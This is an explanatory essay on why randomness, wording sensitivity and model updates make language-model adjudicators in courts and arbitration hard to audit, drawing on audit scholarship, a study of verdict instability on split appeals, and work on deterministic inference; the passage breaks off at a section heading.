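# Randomness, wording effects and model updates as obstacles to auditing AI adjudicators

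## How audits of algorithmic decisions work and what they assume

An AI adjudicator is a language model, together with its instructions and settings, that a court or other body uses to decide a legal dispute or a question within one. An audit is an outside check of how a decision-maker reaches its decisions. The auditor can inspect records, or test behaviour by submitting cases and comparing the results. Courts and arbitration bodies have begun to use language models to draft orders and propose awards, and one argument for extending their use is that software is easier to audit than a judge. An auditor can quickly submit the same case to software twice, or resubmit it with the defendant's race changed, but cannot run either test on a judge, who would remember the first hearing.

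Scholars developed that argument for fixed scoring functions, an older kind of software that always gives the same score for the same facts about a person. A language model, by contrast, can return opposite verdicts on the same file, and a change of wording that no lawyer would think relevant can alter the result. The companies that supply these models also change or withdraw them. How much each of these differences matters to an auditor depends on the assumptions behind the original argument.

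### Why an algorithm looked easier to question than a person

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) addresses the problem that discrimination is illegal under American law but very hard to prove. It starts with human decision-makers. A rejected job applicant who suspects bias has to provide some evidence of the employer's reasons. The employer may lie about those reasons or not know them, since psychologists have found that people often make up reasons for their choices afterwards and believe them.

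In one experiment that Kleinberg and colleagues cite, researchers sent employers in Boston and Chicago fictitious résumés that differed only in the applicant's name, and the white-sounding names drew 50% more calls for interview. This is good evidence about employers in general, but almost no evidence about any particular refusal. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a Black prisoner sentenced to death offered statistics on race and capital punishment in Georgia, but the US Supreme Court wanted proof of discrimination in his own case. Comparing individual applicants is also difficult when there are few of them. If a firm has hired ten people in five years and twenty qualifications might plausibly matter, nobody will find two applicants alike enough to compare. Asking a manager what he would have done had the applicant been a man is not much use either, because even an honest manager can only guess.

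An auditor can find out how a scoring algorithm behaves by running it. Kleinberg and colleagues grant that reading the code will not reveal what a program does, and they treat this as a mathematical limit that more effort would not remove. The auditor can instead change one feature of the applicant, run the rule again and compare the two results. Kleinberg and colleagues write that anyone with access to the rule "need never be surprised by its decisions".

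Their account depends on a distinction between two programs that people often treat as one. The "screener" takes the facts about one person and returns a prediction, such as expected sales or the risk of missing a court date. The "trainer" is the procedure that produces the screener from past data. The people who build the trainer choose which outcome to predict, which facts to make available and which past cases to learn from. A police department that trains on arrests will rank recruits differently from one that trains on rapport with residents. Once people have made those choices, the screener follows mechanically, and any discrimination in the screening breaks down into contributions from the choice of outcome, the choice of inputs and the training procedure. The auditor therefore inspects what went into the trainer and experiments with the screener. An outsider can also rerun the training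 on the same data, and if the result predicts much better than the firm's own screener, the firm needs to explain the difference.

Bail is the example closest to adjudication. Judges in New York decide whom to detain before trial by estimating who will fail to appear in court. Kleinberg and colleagues estimate that a model using only age, the current charge and the prior record could cut the jail population by 42% with no rise in missed appearances. Those few fields are much simpler than a contested case file, which contains pleadings from both sides.

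The paper requires that the training data, the objective and the resulting rule be stored and opened to inspection and experiment. It warns that without such safeguards, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. Its framework covers cases where trainer, screener and dataset are all "fixed, stored objects". It leaves out web search and online advertising, where the system retrains constantly and the operator may not keep enough to reconstruct it as it stood at a given moment. The paper suggests that a statute could require operators to keep such records, as the Dodd-Frank Act did for every transaction in the swaps market after the 2008 crash. A footnote limits the whole analysis to screening algorithms of this trainer-and-screener type and says that other kinds of algorithms and decisions "will require an independent analysis". Citing the paper in favour of language models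 as judges therefore extends it to a case it set aside.

### Four audit operations

A decision rule can be written as a function f that maps a case x to an outcome f(x). This notation assumes that the same x always gives the same outcome, that x consists of facts and not of phrasing, that the same f applies to everybody, and that f does not change over time. Different audit operations rely on different assumptions, so it helps to consider each one separately.

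Replay is the simplest audit method. The auditor takes a past case x with its recorded outcome y, runs the rule f on x again and checks whether f(x) = y. If they differ, the record is wrong, somebody overrode the rule, or the program under test is not the one that decided the case. Replay requires the rule to give the same output every time it runs on the same input.

*Accountable Algorithms*, a post by computer scientist Edward Felten on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, explains that anyone can check an algorithm by running it and comparing the results if it is public and deterministic (free of chance) and all its inputs are known. Randomness and secret inputs make checking harder. Suppose airport rules send 5% of passengers, picked at random, to be searched. A passenger who suspects that an officer singled him out cannot find out by rerunning the lottery,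 because an honest lottery would pick him again only one time in twenty. If the rules also send everyone on a secret list to be searched, he cannot rerun the process at all, because he does not have the list. Felten argues that a process can be unpredictable beforehand and still be checked afterwards, provided the authority uses cryptographic commitments to bind itself in advance to its list and its random draws.

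A reader of the CITP post pointed out, and Felten accepted, that a passenger could find out whether he was on the list by flying often. Under the honest lottery, only one passenger in 8,000 would be searched on three trips out of three. Repetition therefore shows a person's odds of being selected, but not whether any single selection was honest. An auditor of a randomised adjudicator is in the same position.

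Kleinberg and colleagues value the counterfactual test above any other operation. The auditor builds x′, identical to x except for one feature such as a party's race, and compares f(x) with f(x′). If the function is fixed, one pair is enough to show whether the feature affects the outcome in that case, because nothing else could cause a difference. The résumé experiment needed many employers and still showed less. However, the counterfactual test is known to miss proxies. A rule that never receives race as an input may rely on a correlated feature, such as neighbourhood, and changing only the race field will not reveal this.

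This test requires indifference to irrelevant wording as well as repeatability. A scoring function meets this requirement automatically, because race is a value in a column and the auditor can change that value and nothing else. A case file written in prose has no such column. To change a party's race, the auditor has to change a name, a description or perhaps a line of testimony, so every edit to the facts also changes the wording. A language model gives a function g on texts, and many different texts t₁, t₂ and so on describe the same case x. The decision f(x) is well defined only if g(t₁) = g(t₂) for every such pair. Otherwise, an auditor who sees the verdict change cannot tell from one pair whether race or phrasing caused it. Separating the two effects takes many runs and some statistics.

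A third operation checks whether the decision-maker applied the same rule f to every case i, so that yᵢ = f(xᵢ). In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) call this procedural regularity, meaning that decisions follow an announced set of rules "consistently applied in each case". Publishing the rule does not prove that it was followed. A person picked for a tax audit may read the whole rule and still wonder whether an official applied it to him or acted on a whim, especially where chance plays a part. Publishing the source code does little better if the system learned its rule from data, because the code shows the learning method but not the rule. Kroll and colleagues therefore want designers to build the means of proof into the system before anyone uses it.

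Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that procedural regularity guarantees only consistency. A program that ruled against every tenant in every eviction case would meet that standard. They also describe techniques for building nondiscrimination into a system, but Pauline Kim, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, disagrees with them on this subject. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, Kim (2017) argues that bias often originates in broader social processes and not in the code, so a carefully designed system can still absorb old prejudices, and only its actual outcomes will show whether it has discriminatory effects. Kroll and colleagues had read a Supreme Court decision, *Ricci v. DeStefano*, as an obstacle to correcting an algorithm once such effects are discovered. Kim reads the decision narrowly. In her view, it concerned an employer who acted against identifiable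 people because of race, and it leaves institutions free to revise an algorithm for future cases.

Kim seems plainly right that auditors need to look at outcomes in bulk. Kroll and colleagues come close to conceding this when they note that a person who checks only his own decision cannot detect properties that exist only across people, such as nondiscrimination. Kim's kind of audit also works when an adjudicator's verdicts vary at random from run to run, an advantage that neither side had reason to discuss in 2017. Replaying one case may then prove nothing, but the rate at which tenants win over a thousand cases remains informative. A rule that changes while the thousand cases accumulate is a harder problem for this kind of audit, because the rate then describes a mixture of rules, some of them no longer in use.

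The last operation is applying an audit's result to later cases. If an auditor tests a system in March and a court relies on the report in September, the inference holds only if the system's rule is the same function in both months. The usual complaint about scoring functions was that they changed too little. Kleinberg and colleagues worry about public agencies that cannot afford vendors' updates and keep using "zombie predictions", a term from a study of bail reform for predictions based on out-of-date data.

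A system can have some of these properties and lack others. If a machine decided every case by tossing a coin, its rule would never change and wording would not affect its decisions, but replaying a case would give a different result half the time. A frozen model with no randomness would pass every replay, but its choice between landlord and tenant might still depend on whether the file called the flat "damp" or "wet". An institution that fixes one property, and shows that it has, may therefore not help an auditor whose test depends on another.

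### What a language model puts in the place of f

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. A reasoned decision takes hundreds or thousands of these picks, including those that state the verdict.

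For an auditor, the outcome y of an AI adjudicator depends on five things, which one can write as y = F(w, p, s, h, z):

- w is the weights, the billions of numbers that training produced and that determine how the model gets from the text so far to the next token. A snapshot is a dated version of a model whose weights the provider says it will not change.
- p is the prompt, meaning all the text that the model receives: instructions, case file and question.
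- s is the settings. The one that matters most here is temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each next word.
- h is the harness, the software around the model. It includes hidden instructions, search tools and the code that passes the result of one step on to the next.
- z is chance, or whatever still differs between two runs when the other four are the same.

The case x is now part of the prompt, along with instructions that the parties may never see because the harness supplies them. Two auditors who test the same case with different instructions are therefore testing different functions. Even if an auditor holds w, p, s and h fixed, the result is a probability that a given party wins, called the verdict probability. This reduces to the original f(x) only when the probability is zero or one.

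The trainer is harder to examine than the screener. In the hiring example, the firm chooses an outcome, gathers data and builds a screener from them, and an outsider can demand to see all three. A general-purpose language model comes from a provider that trained it on a very large body of text for many uses, and the court or arbitration body then adds instructions and perhaps some examples. Predicting who should win was never the training objective. The data and training code belong to a company that is not a party to the dispute and has commercial reasons to keep them private. Kleinberg and colleagues noted a smaller version of this problem with vendors who sell algorithms to public agencies and guard the details as intellectual property. In practice, auditors of a language model lose much of the inspection half of the audit Kleinberg and colleagues describe and have to rely on the experimental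 half, which requires the four properties above.

### AI adjudicators in use

The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit body that administers private dispute resolution, opened its AI Arbitrator in November 2025. Its launch notice, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), limited the system to two-party construction disputes argued in writing without a hearing. The association's *AI Arbitrator* page now lists commercial cases as well. Both parties have to opt in. They submit position statements and evidence, the system summarises their claims, and they correct or confirm the summaries. The system then analyses the key issues and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, makes any changes he or she thinks necessary, and issues the final version. The association advertises cost savings of 35–45%. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator*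 (2026) reported that the system had not yet produced its first award as of March 2026.

Whether this counts as an AI adjudicator depends on how much the draft influences the arbitrator. The American Arbitration Association tells prospective users that the system is mainly a tool for analysis and summary and that only the human decides. But in the association's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution*, its chief information officer, Diana Didia, distinguishes the AI Arbitrator from ordinary summarising tools because it proposes outcomes, which arbitrators must then validate. Kleinberg and colleagues expected such hybrids and thought them manageable, because good records would show where the human overrode the machine. Here those records would have to come from the association, since the parties see neither the issue analysis nor the draft award and cannot tell from the final award which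 parts the arbitrator changed.

Much of the system also lies in its harness. Didia mentions engineered prompts, a defined body of source material, and retrieval, in which software finds relevant passages and places them in the prompt. The American Arbitration Association's *Release Notes* for July 2026 list repairs to the surrounding software. In earlier versions, the step that determined the award could draw on the issue analysis before it was complete, and an assistant for arbitrators could return the same answer about different documents. Arbitrators can also edit and regenerate the issue analysis, so one case may have several analyses. A bug like the one that fed unfinished analysis into the award could change a proposed outcome without any change to the model's weights, and an auditor who had recorded only the model's name could not detect it.

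Didia accepts that an institution has to validate its system again whenever the underlying model is upgraded, and adds that many organisations have no repeatable process for doing so or cannot see which models their tools run on.

The association also sells a Resolution Simulator, which offers outsiders one partial way to test the AI Arbitrator. It gives a single party a non-binding decision and, according to the American Arbitration Association (2026), uses the same reasoning and analysis as the AI Arbitrator. A party could presumably run it twice with one fact changed, as a crude counterfactual test. But the simulator works from only one side's submissions, and the American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the AAA® AI Arbitrator* warns readers against confusing the two products.

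Public courts are trying similar tools. CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* reported that the Los Angeles County Superior Court began a pilot in February 2026 with software from the company Learned Hand, which drafts orders and research memos for judges. Judges have used it mainly in civil cases so far, though documents CalMatters obtained point to possible uses in criminal ones. The tool combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so an auditor would have to track three providers' weights. Learned Hand says it tests for bias and accuracy, but it had not published the results when CalMatters wrote about the pilot.

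## Why a language model can answer the same question differently

A language model can produce different verdicts on the same case file for two reasons. First, the software picks its words partly at random by design, though some operators can switch this off. Second, the arithmetic behind each pick varies slightly with how busy the server is, and removing that variation requires special software that slows the server down. In the notation y = F(w, p, s, h, z), both effects are part of z, the element of chance.

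### How the software picks each word

Suppose an AI adjudicator has written most of a decision on an appeal and has reached the words "we therefore". The model computes a score, which engineers call a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(ℓᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ / T)

Here ℓᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary, and T is the temperature. The software divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment per token, each with a length equal to that token's probability. It then draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose segment contains it.

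If only two tokens have any real chance and "affirm" scores 0.5 higher than "reverse", the formula gives "affirm" a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5 / T)). That is 0.62 at temperature 1, 0.73 at temperature 0.5 and 0.99 at temperature 0.1. The scores, and therefore the model's assessment of the appeal, are the same in all three cases. Temperature changes only how heavily the draw favours the higher-scoring token.

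Lowering the temperature makes replay much more reliable. At temperature 1, two runs from this point disagree with probability 2 × 0.62 × 0.38, or about 47%, so an auditor who replayed an honestly recorded decision would get the opposite verdict almost half the time. At temperature 0.1, the auditor would get the opposite verdict about once in 75 attempts. At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips the random draw and takes the highest-scoring token, a method called greedy decoding.

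Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes another setting that affects the draw, top-p, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total and discards the rest. With top-p at 0.6, "affirm" would reach the total by itself, so the adjudicator would affirm every time. A party that otherwise had a 38% chance of winning would then have none.

### How an early word can decide the case

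Each token the model picks becomes part of the text, so the probabilities of all later tokens depend on it. Most of the randomness in a verdict may come from tokens picked long before the verdict itself appears.

Suppose a building dispute depends on whether the contractor gave timely notice of a delay. Early in its reasoning, the model might have a 60% chance of describing the notice clause as a strict condition and a 40% chance of describing it as a formality. If the owner wins 95% of the time after the first description and 10% of the time after the second, the owner's overall chance of winning is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10, or 61%. An auditor who checked the probability of the final word in a single run would find 95% or 10% and would probably conclude that the case was clear. Running the case many times from the beginning would show that it was close.

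Such a split can happen at many points in a long text. If the most likely token had a 99.9% probability at every step, only about 14% of runs would select it throughout a 2,000-token decision. Most departures are harmless, such as "since" in place of "because", but some change which argument comes next.

This matters more for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. Most leading models now work this way.

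### Why many users cannot set the temperature

Providers have been removing developers' control over temperature, the obvious setting to lower when answers vary. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and the similar setting top-k, and warns that some values will make a request fail. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* says that the temperature for that model, released in June 2026, must be 1.0 or left out. OpenAI imposed the same limit on at least some GPT-5 models. In the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a developer who had requested a temperature of 0.1 posted an error message saying that only the default value of 1 would work.

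Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* strongly recommends a temperature of 1.0 because Google optimised the model's reasoning for that value, and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse results. Looping is a well-known fault of greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most likely next word. Once a text starts to repeat itself, further repetition can become the most likely continuation, and a long chain of reasoning gives this many chances to happen.

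Two newer Gemini models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, accept old settings such as temperature but ignore them, according to a Google migration guide described in a 2026 blog post by the software developer Vincent Schmalbach. Under the guide, future generations will reject these settings with an error. An arbitration body using either of the two current models could therefore request and log a temperature of zero even though the setting had no effect on the answer. An auditor who relied on that log would expect a replay to match and might suspect tampering if it did not.

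Users of Fable 5.2 cannot avoid the chain of reasoning by asking for only a verdict, because Anthropic keeps the reasoning step permanently on. The model determines how much reasoning to produce, though users can choose among five levels of effort. The guide also describes display options that hide or summarize the reasoning, so an auditor with two conflicting decisions may be unable to find where the reasoning diverged.

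### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

Where a model does accept a temperature of zero, the random draw disappears, but rounding can still lead to different text. Google Cloud says that responses at this setting are "mostly deterministic" and that a small amount of variation is still possible.

Computers store most fractional and very large numbers in a floating-point format, which keeps a limited number of digits. A machine that keeps three significant digits can therefore get two different totals for 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1,000 + 4 makes 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the total. Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM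 Inference*, took eight numbers whose true sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

A language model performs a very large number of additions to score each token, and the order of those additions slightly affects the scores. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most language models, split the work among many cores that finish at unpredictable times, but the operations that a model uses to generate text rarely depend on which core finishes first. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argues that the common explanation for changes in the order, the timing of the cores, is mostly wrong. In a test described in its post, multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result each time.

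The results of a model's calculations depend on how many requests the server is handling. Servers process many users' requests in a batch because this uses the chip more efficiently, and the software divides up the additions according to the batch's size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chip with two processors that must add four numbers, a, b, c and d, for each request. With one request in the batch, the chip splits the job between the processors and computes (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests, each processor can take whole requests, so it adds a, b, c and d in sequence. The two answers can differ in their last digits.

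The outcome of a legal dispute could therefore depend on how many other people were using the same service at the time. Their requests change only how the server groups the additions, and their text does not mix with the case file. The server would return the same answer if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but a court can see and control only its own request.

Errors this small usually have no effect. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that the highest-scoring token normally stays highest, but when two candidates are nearly tied, a tiny error can reverse their order, and the whole text can diverge from that word onward. Rounding would not normally close the gap of 0.5 between "affirm" and "reverse", but several thousand tokens of reasoning are likely to include a point where two candidates are much closer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism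 in LLM Inference*, a paper from the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, found the problem especially pronounced in reasoning models, where rounding differences in early tokens grew into different chains of reasoning and affected accuracy. It also traced differences to the number and version of the GPUs.

Thinking Machines Lab tested the effect on Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large model whose weights anyone can download. It submitted the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with the model's reasoning mode off, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd token, where Feynman's birthplace begins: 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". More differences appeared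 after that.

The company then replaced the parts of the software that change the order of addition with versions that keep it fixed for any batch size. All 1,000 texts came out identical, which is strong evidence that the changing order caused the differences. The experiment is weaker evidence about adjudication, because the company counted distinct texts, not distinct conclusions. Even the first difference among the earlier texts did not change the facts, since Queens is in New York City.

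### What exact repetition costs

Software with this property is called batch-invariant. It is slower because it must add numbers in the same order for every batch, even when another order would be faster. In a speed test with a smaller Qwen model on one GPU, Thinking Machines Lab generated 1,000 short answers in 26 seconds with ordinary software, 55 seconds with its first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after improving one component. It had not seriously tried to optimise the rest.

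Two widely used open-source programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, have since added the method. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still labels the feature as beta. The models it lists as verified all have downloadable weights and include versions of DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The feature works above temperature zero if the user supplies a seed, a number that determines the sequence of random draws. SGLang's deterministic mode also supports random sampling.

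Estimates of the cost vary a good deal:

- LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang, compared with about 62% for the improved Thinking Machines version.
- *IsoMoE* (2026) cites a less favourable result for the same program, a fall of up to 52% in the amount of text generated per second when it ran Llama-3 models on Nvidia's H100 chips.
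- Zhao and colleagues measured a fall of up to 74% for vLLM, using three much larger models. On 300 requests modelled on real traffic, vLLM needed 37 seconds to finish generating in its ordinary mode and 124 seconds in its batch-invariant mode.

These figures suggest that exact repetition takes between a third more and nearly four times as much computing time. They can't be used to rank the two programs, because the models, chips and workloads differed.

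That is a serious expense for a company serving millions of users, but it looks small for a court. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, so a case with a 200,000-token file and a decision with 20,000 tokens of reasoning would cost $2.40. Anthropic does not list a batch-invariant option among the model's baseline settings, but if it sold one at four times the price, the case would cost about $7 more.

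Faster methods are also appearing. CoRun, a system built by Zhao and colleagues, keeps the faster ordinary software and controls the batch size instead. It processes each prompt alone, then generates the answers in batches that it always fills to 256 places, adding dummy entries if necessary. CoRun generated between 15% and 324% more text per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. Zhao and colleagues tested repetition directly on only 32 prompts for each of three models, with at most eight tokens of output per prompt. For a decision thousands of tokens long, the guarantee rests on their mathematical proof and their checks that the underlying software behaves as the proof assumes. CoRun also suits busy servers better than quiet ones. With a single active request, it became slower than the batch-invariant mode once the batch had more than 64 places.

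*LLM-42* (2026) instead describes a system that generates text at full speed, periodically checks it with a slower method that always uses the same batch size, and goes back to correct the text wherever the results differ. A provider can apply the check only to the requests that need it, so legal customers could get repeatable decisions without the service slowing down for everyone else.

A court or arbitration body with its own server might not need any of this. If it ran a downloadable model and processed one case at a time, the batch size would always be one, and the order of addition should stay the same. This would leave much of the chip's capacity unused, but an institution that decides a few dozen cases a day probably wouldn't need it.

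None of these methods makes a decision repeatable on every machine. Zhao and colleagues limit their guarantee to the same type of chip, software versions, number format and division of work among GPUs. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) offers a way to get the same results when the number of GPUs sharing the calculation changes. *IsoMoE* describes other work that makes different hardware produce identical results, either by running the same code on all of it or by imitating a GPU's arithmetic on an ordinary processor. Without such tools, an auditor who wants to replay a two-year-old award needs the same kind of chip and the same software, as well as the weights, prompt and seed.

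### Closed commercial services

The large closed services do not appear to offer an equivalent guarantee. Google Cloud lets users fix a seed but calls the result a "best effort" and does not guarantee deterministic output. The baseline settings that Anthropic lists for Fable 5.2 do not include a seed. Users of these services cannot install batch-invariant software, since the provider runs the server, and they cannot find out how large the batch was when the model produced a particular decision.

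Anthropic's guide describes a further obstacle for outside auditors. Some adjudication systems work in stages within one conversation, for instance analysing the issues and then drafting the award, and the reasoning from the first stage can form part of the input to the second. Anthropic ties Fable 5.2's reasoning to the customer's account. If an auditor replays the stored conversation from an unlinked account, Anthropic's software removes the earlier reasoning before the model receives the input, and the request still succeeds. On some platforms the auditor can ask for a list of what was removed. An auditor who did not know to ask would unknowingly be testing the second stage on different input from that used to produce the award.

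The drafting tool being tested in the Los Angeles court relies on three commercial providers. Unless the vendor has private arrangements with all three, neither it nor the court can promise that running the tool again will produce the same draft order.

### What a successful replay would prove

Suppose an operator met all these conditions, and an auditor replayed a past decision and got exactly the same text. That would be good evidence that the stated model produces this decision when given the stated file, settings and seed, and that nobody edited the text afterwards or substituted another model. This evidence would be very useful to a court investigating a complaint of tampering.

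Replaying a case with the same seed reproduces the verdict, but it does not show that the verdict was more than luck. In the appeal example at temperature 1, about 62% of possible seeds lead to "affirm" and 38% to "reverse". If seed 42 produces "affirm", every replay with seed 42 will too, yet the appellant might have won with another seed. An operator who could choose the seed after seeing the results would also have a good chance of choosing the winner, because five attempts with different seeds would produce at least one "reverse" about 91% of the time. To prevent this, the operator must commit to a seed before the case begins, much as an airport authority could commit in advance to its lottery for searching passengers.

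Greedy decoding uses no random seed, but it can make a close verdict look just as settled as a fixed seed can. If the two words had probabilities of 50.1% and 49.9%, the software would choose the first every time, but the margin would be so small that running the model on a different chip might reverse the verdict.

Some cases do seem close enough that something has to break the tie, and a fixed rule at least treats identical files identically. But the parties would surely want to know that their case was a near tie, and a system that always returns the same text hides this from them. *Stochastic CHAOS* opposes deterministic inference on related grounds and favours studying the whole distribution of a model's outputs.

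The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because batch-invariant software works with any seed. An auditor could run the appeal with seeds 1 to 1,000, count the verdicts, and still reproduce any single run exactly. If about 620 of the verdicts were to affirm, the appeal was close, even though seed 42 returned the same judgment every time.

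## How often verdicts change when the same case is asked again

The main experiment on real court cases is almost two years old. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked three leading models about 500 disputes, repeating each question 20 times per model in identical words. They knew of no earlier test of this kind on legal questions. Newer models have since replaced all three and may do better or worse.

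### Five hundred split appeals

The disputes came from the US federal Courts of Appeals, where three judges typically hear each case. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme used only decisions in which one judge had dissented. They dropped very short opinions, which tend to depend on simple procedural points, and very long ones, which are hard to summarise. They also dropped cases under state law, because it differs from state to state.

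OpenAI's o1 model then condensed each case to three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side. Its instructions were to present both sides with equal strength, to give no hint of who had won, and to change the names, since the models had almost certainly seen the original opinions in training. The questions averaged 665 words. Each asked the model answering it to think step by step about which party should win, and a second message asked it to name the winner.

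Blair-Stanek and Van Durme set the temperature to zero and chose the other settings to minimise variation, including a fixed seed for GPT-4o. They measured stability, the share of runs that produce the most common verdict. If one party wins 14 runs out of 20, stability is 70%. Stability cannot fall below 50% because there are only two possible winners. They called a model unstable on a question if even one run gave a different verdict from the rest. Claude 3.5 was unstable on 53 of the 500 questions (10.6%), GPT-4o on 215 (43.0%) and Gemini 1.5 on 252 (50.4%).

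For GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, a disproportionate number of the unstable questions had stability just under 100%, meaning that only one or two runs gave a different verdict. Claude 3.5 had no such cluster. Its verdicts changed on far fewer questions, but on those questions the runs were often widely split.

The researchers also tested o1, whose temperature OpenAI had fixed at 1, on 50 of the questions. It was unstable on 14 of them, or 28%, with a margin of error of 12 percentage points. This is the closest of the four results to present conditions, because many current models also reason at length and do not let users lower the temperature. GPT-4o was unstable more often than o1, even though it ran at temperature zero. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time, so the choice of model may matter more than the temperature setting.

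The three main models were mostly unstable on different questions, which suggests that the difficulty of a case is not the only cause of instability. All three were unstable on 24 questions, about twice the 11.5 that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme would expect by chance. The correlation between any two models' stability scores was between 0.12 and 0.18, where 1 would mean that the scores rose and fell together exactly. An auditor therefore cannot reliably find one model's unstable cases by testing another.

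Twenty identical verdicts at temperature zero do not prove that a case is clear, because removing the random draw can hide a nearly even split between verdicts. Claude 3.5's low figure could reflect a stronger lean toward one verdict or just fewer rounding differences on its servers. Outsiders cannot tell which because the systems are closed.

### Sound reasons for opposite verdicts

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme had a legal expert read pairs of answers in which a model had reached opposite verdicts on the same question. The expert found no unsound legal analysis in any of them. The verdicts differed because the arguments or interests were weighted differently.

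One of the 24 questions that divided all three models came from a 1994 Colorado case. A state law denied certain criminal-justice records to anyone who wanted them for direct-mail advertising. Two law partners and the director of a recovery programme argued that this violated their right to free speech. Such a restriction on commercial speech must be "no more extensive than is necessary" to serve the state's interest, and reasonable lawyers can disagree about what is necessary. The models' rulings differed on whether the law met this standard. Stability was 60% for GPT-4o, 55% for Claude 3.5 and 50% for Gemini 1.5, which ruled for each side in 10 of its 20 runs.

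An auditor who read one of these decisions would find the right legal test, a defensible application of it and a conclusion that followed. The same would be true of the opposite decision. An auditor can find a misquoted statute or an unaddressed argument by reading the reasons, but cannot tell from them that the other party would have won on the next run.

This also limits what a human reviewer can add. An arbitrator who receives one draft award and checks that it is sound would presumably approve whichever draft the software happened to produce. Several drafts from separate runs would at least show the arbitrator that the case was close.

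Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare the models to James Shull, a Virginia judge who settled a child-custody dispute by tossing a coin. The state's Supreme Court permanently removed him from the bench. A model's chance verdict is harder to recognize than a coin toss because it comes with a competent legal analysis.

### Cases on which judges had disagreed

A court could not expect verdicts to change in 10% or 50% of its ordinary cases, because appeals panels often agree and the experiment used only cases in which they disagreed. The instruction to present both sides with equal strength probably made those cases even closer. GPT-4o picked the actual winner 53.9% of the time, Claude 3.5 52.9% and Gemini 1.5 46.4%, so none did much better than chance. The models agreed with one another more often, in 70% to 79% of comparisons. One explanation Blair-Stanek and Van Durme offer is that the short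 summaries leaned towards one side, while the judges had the full record.

Questions with a settled rule seem to produce much less variation. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes an April 2026 lecture by the law professor Eric Posner, who had tested models and human judges on a choice-of-law problem, where the court must decide which jurisdiction's law applies. The human judges reached inconsistent outcomes, while the models applied the rules with complete consistency and made no mistakes. A case about an unpaid invoice or a missed filing deadline is probably more like that problem than like a split appeal.

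The decisions that reach an auditor are probably less stable than the docket as a whole, because parties are more likely to fight over close disputes and to complain about the results.

### How many runs it takes

Twenty runs will miss some unstable cases. Suppose that one party's verdict probability is p and that each run is independent of the others. The chance that n runs all return the same verdict is

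pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.95, the favoured party loses one run in twenty, yet 20 runs will all agree 36% of the time. The rates that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme measured are therefore minimums, and more runs would have exposed more unstable questions. The chance of a unanimous result falls slowly when the verdict is lopsided:

| Verdict probability | 2 runs agree | 20 runs agree | 60 runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|
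| 0.99 | 98% | 82% | 55% |
| 0.95 | 91% | 36% | 5% |
| 0.90 | 82% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 0.80 | 68% | 1% | almost never |

The column for two runs describes an ordinary replay, which compares one new run with the recorded one. Even at a verdict probability of 0.80, a replay would match the recorded verdict about two times in three.

An auditor usually needs the reverse calculation, estimating p from the observed runs. If n runs all agree, solving (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the highest probability q of the other verdict that is still plausible at 95% confidence. For 20 runs, q is 14%. Lowering it to 5% takes 59 unanimous runs, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. At $2.40 a run, the price worked out earlier for a long case file on Claude Fable 5.2, 299 runs would cost about $720. That is prohibitive for a small claim, though minor in a large commercial dispute.

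Split results are also imprecise. If one party wins 14 of 20 runs, the result is compatible with a win probability anywhere from 46% to 88%, so an auditor cannot tell which party the model favours. About 1,000 runs would narrow the range to roughly three percentage points on either side.

It is reasonable to assume that repeated runs are independent when the software draws words at random with a fresh seed each time. That assumption is doubtful at temperature zero, where the variation depends on how busy the server is. Twenty requests sent within a minute may return the same verdict because the server load was much the same for all of them. An auditor who tests a closed service at temperature zero should therefore spread the runs over several days and times of day.

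### A judge's repeated queries

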